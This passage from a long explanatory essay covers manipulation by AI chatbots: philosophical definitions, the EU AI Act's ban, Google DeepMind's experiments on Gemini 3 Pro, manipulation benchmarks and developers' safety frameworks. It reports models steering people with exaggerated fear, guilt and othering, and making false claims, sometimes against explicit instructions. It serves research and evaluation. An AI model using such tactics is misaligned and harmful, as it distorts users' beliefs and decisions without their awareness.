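| Hidden influence (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum) | No | Only if the campaign means to hide the errors | No, if she recognizes the pressure | No | Yes, if she doesn't notice |
| Indifference to reasons (Klenk) | Only if the campaign doesn't care whether the facts show her reasons | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
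| Degrading decisions (El-Sayed and colleagues) | Only if she can't follow them | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Only the literal version of the bypassing-reason account implies that none of the five cases is manipulation, which is a good reason to reject that version. The other accounts agree most about the last two columns. Under all of them, the justified warning is not manipulation, even though it works mainly through fear, and the sponsored recommendation can be, even though it consists of true statements about books. Checking whether a message contains an argument is therefore a poor way to tell whether it is manipulative.

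The accounts differ most clearly on the partly false case. Under those that depend on intention, the campaign is not manipulative if it never meant to deceive anyone, even though Dana is as badly misinformed as she would be by a liar. This matters in practice because models in the UK studies made many false claims without being told to lie. Accounts based on the effect on Dana's decision, or on the campaign's indifference, fit the case better.

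On the hidden-influence account, even with the payment disclosed, the sponsored recommendation would still be manipulative unless readers also realized that the payment explained the criticism of the other books. They might not realize this from a "Sponsored" label alone.

### What EU law prohibits

The EU's AI Act covers much less than most of these definitions. Article 5(1)(a), which has applied since February 2025, prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only under further conditions. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the technique must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behavior by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also cause them to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, and be reasonably likely to cause them or someone else significant harm. Arthur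 Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* stresses that a practice is banned only if it meets every condition.

In El-Sayed and colleagues' terms, the Act's prohibition requires both harm in the process and actual or likely harm in the outcome. The justified warning and the dense, true conversation would be legal because they use no manipulative or deceptive technique. The sponsored recommendation may well use one, but buying the wrong $7 book isn't a significant harm. Steering the same reader into a mortgage she can't afford could be. One plea from a companion app takes a minute or so of a user's time, but months of pleas that cut a vulnerable person off from friends could do serious damage. The Act also covers significant harm to a group, so many small losses might together qualify, though it is unclear how many would be needed.

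Lawyers disagree about the role of intent. DLA Piper reports that the European Commission's draft guidelines require no human intent to deceive, only that the system uses the prohibited techniques. Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) interprets the guidelines as requiring, for purposefully manipulative techniques, that the provider or deployer intend to cause significant harm. Recital 29 in the Act's preamble contradicts that reading, stating that such intent isn't necessary if significant harm results from the manipulative practice. The article's wording also supports the broader ban, because a distorting effect is enough even if distortion wasn't the aim. A company therefore can't escape the ban just because its chatbot developed a harmful technique by itself.

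The guidelines also permit "lawful persuasion". Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* explains that the ban applies only if a system distorts behavior beyond lawful persuasion, as does Article 5(1)(b), which protects people who are vulnerable because of, for example, their age or a disability. The guidelines associate lawful persuasion with transparency and respect for people's autonomy, and they allow it to appeal to emotions as well as to reason. This is consistent with the views of most of the philosophers. National authorities enforce Article 5, and eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* notes that they can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of annual global turnover.

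The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has a safety chapter for developers of the most capable models. Developers who sign it agree to assess four specified risks, one of which is harmful manipulation. The code describes this as the strategic distortion of people's behavior or beliefs, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions.

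Article 5 covers what a particular system does to the people who use it, while the code covers what a model could enable someone to do, so under the code a developer has to consider the risk before anyone is harmed. The code also lists persuasion, alongside deception and personalized targeting, as a means of harmful manipulation. A model that is very good at changing minds with facts could therefore count as a risk under the code, even if none of its messages to Dana would break the law.

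## How evaluations can detect manipulation

A developer that has agreed to assess whether its model could manipulate people can examine what the model writes or how it affects the people who read it. Evaluators call features such as an appeal to guilt or false urgency manipulative cues. A model's propensity is how often it produces these cues, and its efficacy is how much it changes what people believe or do. A large test of Google's Gemini 3 Pro suggests that counting cues in transcripts can't replace expensive experiments with human participants, as it could if the cues were what changed people's minds.

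### Three groups, three subjects, three countries

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The researchers work at Google DeepMind, which built the model. The experiments covered public policy, investing and health supplements, and about a third of the participants in each subject went into each of these groups:

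- Explicit steering: the model had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy, and instructions to use specific manipulative cues to achieve it.
- Non-explicit steering: the model had a hidden goal but no instruction to use the cues. Its prompt also told it not to invent misinformation or deceive the participant.
- Flip cards: people turned over cards with short written arguments and did not talk to a model.

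The cards favored one side too, so everyone received a one-sided case. People in the other two groups exchanged at least five rounds of messages with the model.

Participants gave their view on a 0–100 scale before and after. In the policy experiments, they rated their support for a proposal, such as letting the police use live facial recognition. In the others, they divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one, or chose between a strong supplement with side effects and a milder one. The researchers counted a belief as flipped if someone who started on the other side crossed the midpoint. For people who were neutral or already agreed, they counted a belief as strengthened if it moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale, so someone who started at 60 would have to reach 80.

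The researchers also tested whether participants would act, by asking them to sign a petition or see an adviser, and then to commit money. Participants could donate some of their bonus to a campaign group, stake an extra bonus on their investment strategy, or give up some of their bonus for a trial of the supplement. The researchers told them at the end that the campaign groups, funds and supplements did not exist.

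### Eight cues and the model that counts them

With help from outside experts, Akbulut and colleagues chose eight cues from the longer list by El-Sayed and colleagues. Six are appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, false promises, false urgency or scarcity, pressure to conform, and "othering and maligning" (attributing bad qualities to an out-group or blaming it unfairly). The other two are attempts to make people doubt their own perception and attempts to make them doubt the people and institutions around them, such as the news media.

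An appeal to fear counts as a cue only if it exaggerates or invents a danger. An accurate warning to Dana about the accident on her street would not be a cue, which fits what most philosophers think about such warnings. But someone counting cues then has to decide how much fear the facts justify.

The researchers used another language model to do this for every reply in the policy conversations. On clear examples that experts had labeled, this judge was right 94.8% of the time and found 93.8% of the cues. On harder cases, mostly replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, it agreed with human labelers only 57.3% of the time.

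The human labelers may not have been a better standard than the judge. When experts reviewed a small sample of the hard cases, their agreement with the judge was 0.15, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and their agreement with the ordinary labelers was −0.05. So the judge can detect a blatant guilt trip, but neither it nor people seem to label borderline replies reliably. The cue rates are best treated as approximate. The difference between two groups is more trustworthy than either rate, because the same judge labeled both.

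### Three times the cues, much the same outcomes

When instructed to manipulate, Gemini 3 Pro used at least one manipulative cue in 30.3% of its replies. When given only a goal and instructed not to deceive anyone, it still did so in 8.8%. The most common cues were appeals to fear, othering, and appeals to guilt.

The table shows what participants did. The rows for flipped beliefs include only people who started on the other side.

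| Outcome | Flip cards | Model with only a goal | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: flipped belief | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: agreed to sign a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: gave up bonus money | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Investing: flipped preference | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Investing: staked bonus money | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: flipped preference | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: gave up bonus money | 10% | 10% | 11% |

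In conversations about policy, more than three times as many replies contained manipulative cues when the model had instructions to manipulate, yet no outcome differed significantly between the two groups that talked to it. The investing results were mostly similar. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that how often a model tries to manipulate people doesn't reliably predict how much it changes their minds, so evaluators should measure both.

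There were exceptions. The instructions to manipulate made the model better at reversing people's choice of supplement and at strengthening the investment preferences they already had (49% against 42%). The judge read only the policy conversations, so we can't tell whether cues were responsible.

The policy result is also less precise than the size of the study suggests, because only about 500 people in each AI group had started on the other side. The gap in flipped beliefs was about 3.5 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 6, so the instructions could have flipped nearly 10 more people in every 100, or none.

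Not everyone who talked to the manipulative model would have seen a cue, either. If each conversation had five replies and the cues were spread among them at random, the share of people who saw at least one would be

1 − (1 − 0.303)^5 ≈ 84% with instructions to manipulate, and

1 − (1 − 0.088)^5 ≈ 37% without them.

The instructions would then have exposed an extra 47% of people to a cue. If seeing a cue changed the minds of an additional 20 people in 100, the gap between the groups would be about 0.47 × 20 = 9.4 points, which is just inside the margin of error. The experiment makes it unlikely that these cues have a huge effect on policy opinions, but it does not rule out a moderate one.

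A bigger problem is that neither measurement captures manipulation by itself. Counting cues shows that a model tried to manipulate people, but not whether it succeeded. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure of belief change "persuasive efficacy" because it includes any change that good arguments produced. Comparing the model with flip cards doesn't separate manipulation from good arguments either, because a model can also answer objections and supply more information than a set of cards.

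The results also varied widely by subject and country. In 22 of 24 comparisons, participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US. The model given only a goal did worse than the cards at strengthening people's preference for a supplement. Participants rated this version's knowledge at 2.8 out of 5 on health, compared with 4.3 on policy, perhaps because its safety training made it stick closely to its prompt. A developer that tested only health would have concluded that the model was barely persuasive.

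Participants' judgments did little to reveal the difference. On policy, they rated the model told to manipulate 3.5 out of 5 for balance and the other version 3.7. Most book shoppers likewise failed to notice that a chatbot was steering them, so an evaluator can't just ask users whether a model manipulated them.

### Fear and guilt went with less change

Akbulut and colleagues also checked which cues correlated with changes in belief or behavior. After correcting an error in their data filtering, they found that people were less likely to move toward the model's position when the model appealed to fear or guilt. They were more likely to do so when it maligned another group or cast doubt on the people and institutions around them.

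These results don't show that guilt trips backfire or that attacking the media works, because the researchers didn't assign the cues at random and the model may have chosen them in response to the participant. If a participant accepts the chatbot's case after two messages, the conversation stays calm, but if she keeps objecting, the chatbot may run out of facts and start describing injured children. Appeals to fear would then be correlated with failure even if they had persuaded a few people who would otherwise have refused. Similarly, someone who already distrusts newspapers may complain about them, which gives the model a chance to agree, and she may have been easier to persuade from the start.

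Some of the correlations could also be due to chance. Eight cues and four outcomes allow up to 32 tests, though the researchers probably ran fewer because they left out the rarer cues. They did not correct for the number of tests, and in 32 tests, one or two correlations would be expected to look significant even if no cue had any effect.

To measure a cue's effect, researchers have to control who receives it, as De Freitas and colleagues did with the companion's replies to a farewell. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) reports a controlled study of 120 people in which appeals to authority had the largest effect and took the longest to recover from. Google DeepMind's eight cues don't include appeals to authority. The ranking of the cues is tentative because the study was so small.

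The list leaves out false claims and selective criticism, which matter more for this question. A chatbot that sent Dana 37 calm claims, a third of them invented, could score zero, and so could the shopping assistant that dwells on the flaws of every book without a sponsor. The cues mostly describe emotional and social pressure, but the experiments on policy suggest that models change most minds in other ways.

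### Testing models without human listeners

Experiments with thousands of people are slow and expensive, so most evaluations test only what models write. Akbulut and colleagues describe several of these benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tests that researchers can run on any model. DarkBench tests single replies for manipulative design patterns, such as flattering users or trying to keep them in the conversation. It would probably catch a companion app that begs people to stay. But researchers can't use a single reply to detect pressure that builds up over weeks, or to tell whether the user would have left anyway.

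*CogManip* (2026) uses longer conversations. It tested 13 models on 1,000 scenarios each, and an AI judge scored their replies for 15 manipulative strategies. The four models with the highest scores, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek V3.2, were also among the five with the best general ratings. More capable models might therefore manipulate more, but developers' training choices probably matter as well, because GPT-5.4 had the second-best general rating and was not in the high-scoring group.

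How much a model manipulates also depends on the situation, so a benchmark score partly reflects the scenarios and prompts used in the test. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) found that rates varied widely with the scenario and the structure of the prompt, and that tests in a single setting missed the most important differences. The most extreme rates required prompts that explicitly permitted manipulation, which are unusual in deployed products.

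Other tests measure whether a model is willing to persuade people of something harmful. According to Akbulut and colleagues, PersuSafety checks whether models reject unethical persuasion tasks and whether outside pressure changes their answer. Willingness can matter more than skill, as in the conspiracy experiments, where GPT-5.2's refusals to promote the theories would have protected people no matter how persuasive the model could have been.

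A model can pass such a test and still manipulate people, because many manipulative tasks sound harmless. Few models would refuse to recommend a novel, for example. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) examines a more serious case, in which an assistant targets a customer's vulnerability to serve a goal the customer can't see.

*Spontaneous Persuasion* audited models that had not been told to persuade anyone. The researchers turned 40 Reddit posts into questions, had a model play the user in 15 styles, and labeled five models' replies using a list of 40 persuasion techniques. All but three of the 7,657 replies contained at least one technique. Logical appeals appeared in 68.9% of the replies, compared with 22.6% of popular human comments on the same posts.

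*Spontaneous Persuasion* flagged 99.96% of the replies it audited, so its test can't pick out the manipulative ones. Its list of persuasion techniques includes giving someone a reason, which almost any helpful answer does. The audit is more useful for showing how a model's style changes with the topic. In conversations about mental health, 53.1% of replies contained encouragement, compared with 19.6% overall. Encouragement is usually welcome, but users may be most vulnerable in these conversations, and models may rely least on argument. An audit that covered only politics and marketing would therefore give a misleading picture. The paper did not measure whether the replies changed what anyone believed.

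### Replacing people with simulated listeners

A cheaper way to estimate effects is to have one model try to persuade another, then ask the second whether its position has changed. This works only if models respond to persuasion as people do.

Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, tested whether language models find the same replies convincing as people do. They used 3,016 pairs of replies from ChangeMyView, the Reddit forum where people say when a comment has changed their mind. In each pair, one reply had changed the original poster's mind and the other had not. They asked eight models to play the original poster and decide whether each reply was convincing. Agreement with the real posters ranged from 0.08 to 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and GPT-5.5 scored highest.

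The models differed from people particularly when a reply relied only on emotion. Such replies had changed the real poster's mind 41.7% of the time but convinced the models only 24.3% of the time on average. Replies that combined an emotional appeal with a claim to experience or expertise convinced the models more often than they had convinced people.

Only about 60 replies, or 1.0% of the sample, were purely emotional. The human figure of 41.7% therefore has a margin of error of about 12 points, and the true gap could be much smaller or larger than 17 points. The researchers also chose the sample so that half of all replies had succeeded, which means 41.7% is not a normal success rate. Purely emotional replies did somewhat worse than that 50% average with people too, though the difference could be due to chance.

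Still, this bias is a problem for tests of manipulation. An evaluator who used simulated listeners to compare emotional appeals with arguments would probably underestimate the emotional appeals, and might approve a chatbot that persuades people by making them feel guilty because this tactic had no effect on another model.

The wording of the task also matters. When the models had to predict the poster's reaction as an outside observer, all eight became harder to convince. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrongly predicted a change of mind in 8.6% of cases, down from 37.6%. A developer could therefore make a persuader look dangerous or harmless by changing the simulated listener's instructions.

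In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) compared simulated listeners with people who rated their belief after every message from GPT-5. About half of the people hardly changed their belief. The rest changed theirs a lot early on, then drifted partway back. Ordinary simulated listeners did not reproduce these patterns, and the choice of simulator changed which persuader looked most persuasive. One deliberately naive persuader moved an ordinary simulated listener toward the persuader's position but moved a different simulated listener away from it.

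That other simulator keeps an explicit record of related beliefs and updates them with each argument. If its belief that short videos reduce attention spans grows stronger, for example, so does its belief that social media makes people stupid. An AI judge rated its conversations 81 out of 100 for seeming human, compared with 80 for real people and 65 for the ordinary simulator. This is promising, but the rating doesn't show that the same things persuade the simulator and real people.

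Simulated listeners may also change how the persuader behaves. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced participants with a model, Gemini 3 Pro used cues in 22.3% of replies when given only a goal, compared with 8.8% with real people. The prompts may explain part of the increase, because the researchers could make the model more aggressive when no real person would read its messages. The same three cues were most common in both settings, so simulations may be good enough to show which techniques a model tends to use, but they are a poor basis for deciding whether those techniques work.

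### Changing one ingredient at a time

To find out whether a model persuades people by manipulating them, researchers could take a persuasive conversation, change one part of it, and randomly assign people to the original or the altered version. Five changes would be especially informative.

| Change | If most of the effect remains | If most of the effect disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the arguments | Something other than reasons persuades people | People respond to the reasons, or to the appearance of reasons |
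| Remove the emotion | Feelings contribute little | Feelings are needed, and researchers should check whether the facts justify them |
| Replace true claims with false ones that people could catch | People aren't evaluating the claims | People are evaluating them |
| Disclose who wants to persuade them and why | The model doesn't depend on hiding its aim | It depends on hiding its aim, or on trust it would not otherwise have |
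| Explain afterwards what the model did, then ask again | People stand by their new opinion, or can't shake it off | They changed their minds for reasons they now reject |

Each test has a complication. The version of *Just the facts* without counterevidence came close to the first test, but it also differed from the other versions in rapport and storytelling. Researchers could reduce this problem by having a second model remove the arguments from each reply before the participant sees it, while keeping the length and tone the same.

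Removing the emotion is harder, because some facts are frightening even when stated calmly. "A driver hit a child on your street in March" should stay in the unemotional version, because it is also an argument. The researchers should cut only wording that adds to the fear, such as an invitation to imagine the child's last moments.

People have to be able to catch the false claims by thinking. Suppose the chatbot tells Dana that a mile at 20 mph takes no longer than a mile at 30. She can work out that the slower mile takes three minutes instead of two. If this claim persuades people as well as a true one does, they probably aren't checking the argument.

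Disclosing that a campaign pays for a chatbot should make the chatbot less persuasive even if the campaign is honest, because people have good reason to be wary of a source with something to gain. Researchers could compare how disclosure affects claims that people have to take on trust and arguments they can check for themselves. Disclosure gives people a reason to doubt the chatbot's statistics, but not their own arithmetic. If only the statistics lose their effect, people are responding sensibly. If a guilt trip also stops working once people know who wrote it, the guilt probably depended on their thinking that the sender was sincere.

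The debriefing test needs the most care. People who learn that a claim was false should drop any opinion that depended on it, so returning to their old view doesn't show that they reasoned badly. Keeping the new view after learning that its only support was invented would be more worrying, because the persuasion would still be affecting them after they had lost their reason for the view. Researchers would have to compare them with people nobody had tried to persuade, and repeat the question some weeks later in case their first answer was only meant to avoid looking gullible. Experiments like Google DeepMind's already end with a debriefing, so adding one more question would take little extra work.

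### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose researchers test the campaign's chatbot on people who oppose a 20 mph limit. They write a plain and an emotional version, each with no arguments, flawed arguments (with mistakes that people could catch) or sound arguments. The invented numbers below show how many points each version moves opinion compared with a control group.

| Wording | No arguments | Flawed arguments | Sound arguments |
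|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Emotional | 2 | 7 | 8 |

The campaign normally uses the emotional version with sound arguments, which moves people by 8 points. The effect falls to 6 points without the emotion and to 2 without the arguments. If the researchers stopped there, they would conclude that the chatbot persuades mostly through argument and that its emotional language adds little and is harmless.

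The column for flawed arguments shows that emotional wording stops people from noticing bad arguments, even though the emotion hardly persuades anyone by itself. With plain wording, sound arguments work 6 − 2 = 4 points better than flawed ones, but with emotional wording they work only 8 − 7 = 1 point better. Failing to notice bad arguments would make people's decisions worse, which is what several definitions of manipulation have in common. A test that only removed the emotion or the argument would miss this effect.

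Suppose the researchers then disclose the campaign's aim. The plain version with sound arguments falls from 6 points to 5, while the emotional version with flawed arguments falls from 7 to 3. We might expect sensible caution to cause a loss of about 1 point, but the loss of 4 suggests that people trusted the emotional version more than they would have if they had known its purpose.

This experiment would have to be large because the important result is the 3-point difference between an advantage of 4 points and one of 1. If ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, the researchers would need about 2,200 people in each of the four groups being compared to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. All six groups would require about 13,000 people, somewhat more than Google DeepMind recruited. Adjusting for people's earlier opinions would reduce the number needed.

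### What developers do with such tests

Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The framework sets critical capability levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if the company took no precautions. The level for harmful manipulation covers models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes contexts (Axios, *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025).

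Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) still classes manipulation as a form of misuse. Before releasing a new frontier model, the company tests how close the model is to each critical level. It also sets a lower threshold, meant to give warning before a model reaches that level. If a model does reach a critical level, the company must judge that its safeguards have made the risk acceptable before releasing the model to the public.

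Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) found that Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the alert threshold for manipulation. The model changed people's beliefs and behavior more than a non-AI comparison did, but not significantly more than earlier models did. The report calls the manipulation capability level exploratory and says that the framework focuses on harmful outcomes. The rate of manipulative cues therefore doesn't decide whether a model passes.

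That is a reasonable choice for a policy about severe harm, since a guilt trip that changes nobody's mind is unlikely to swing an election. But it means the threshold measures persuasive power more than manipulation. A model that won people over with sound evidence could come closer to the threshold than one that begged and threatened without success. Comparing each model with its predecessors could also miss gradual change. If each new model were slightly more persuasive than the last, the total increase might be large even though no single step was statistically significant. A fixed alert threshold would catch this, but the framework allows the company to adjust its thresholds.

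In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, a post on the company's website, King (2026) cautions that behavior in these experiments doesn't necessarily predict behavior in the real world. The company plans to study audio, video, images and models that act as agents. It is also exploring how to ethically test persuasion about deeply held beliefs. Such tests would help fill one of the largest gaps in the evidence.

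OpenAI had moved in the opposite direction a few months earlier. Its original Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, included persuasion among the capabilities OpenAI rated before release. The April 2025 revision dropped persuasion. OpenAI said it would instead rely on its rules for how models should behave, its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse. These measures can stop a campaign that OpenAI notices, but OpenAI can't learn from them in advance that a new model is much more persuasive than the last.

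In April 2024, Anthropic published an experiment that measured how much its models' written arguments changed people's views. When it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy that October, it acknowledged the risk from highly persuasive models but made no commitments about them, because it considered the capability too poorly understood. All three companies have since signed the EU's code of practice, so they have agreed to assess harmful manipulation even if their own policies set no threshold for it.
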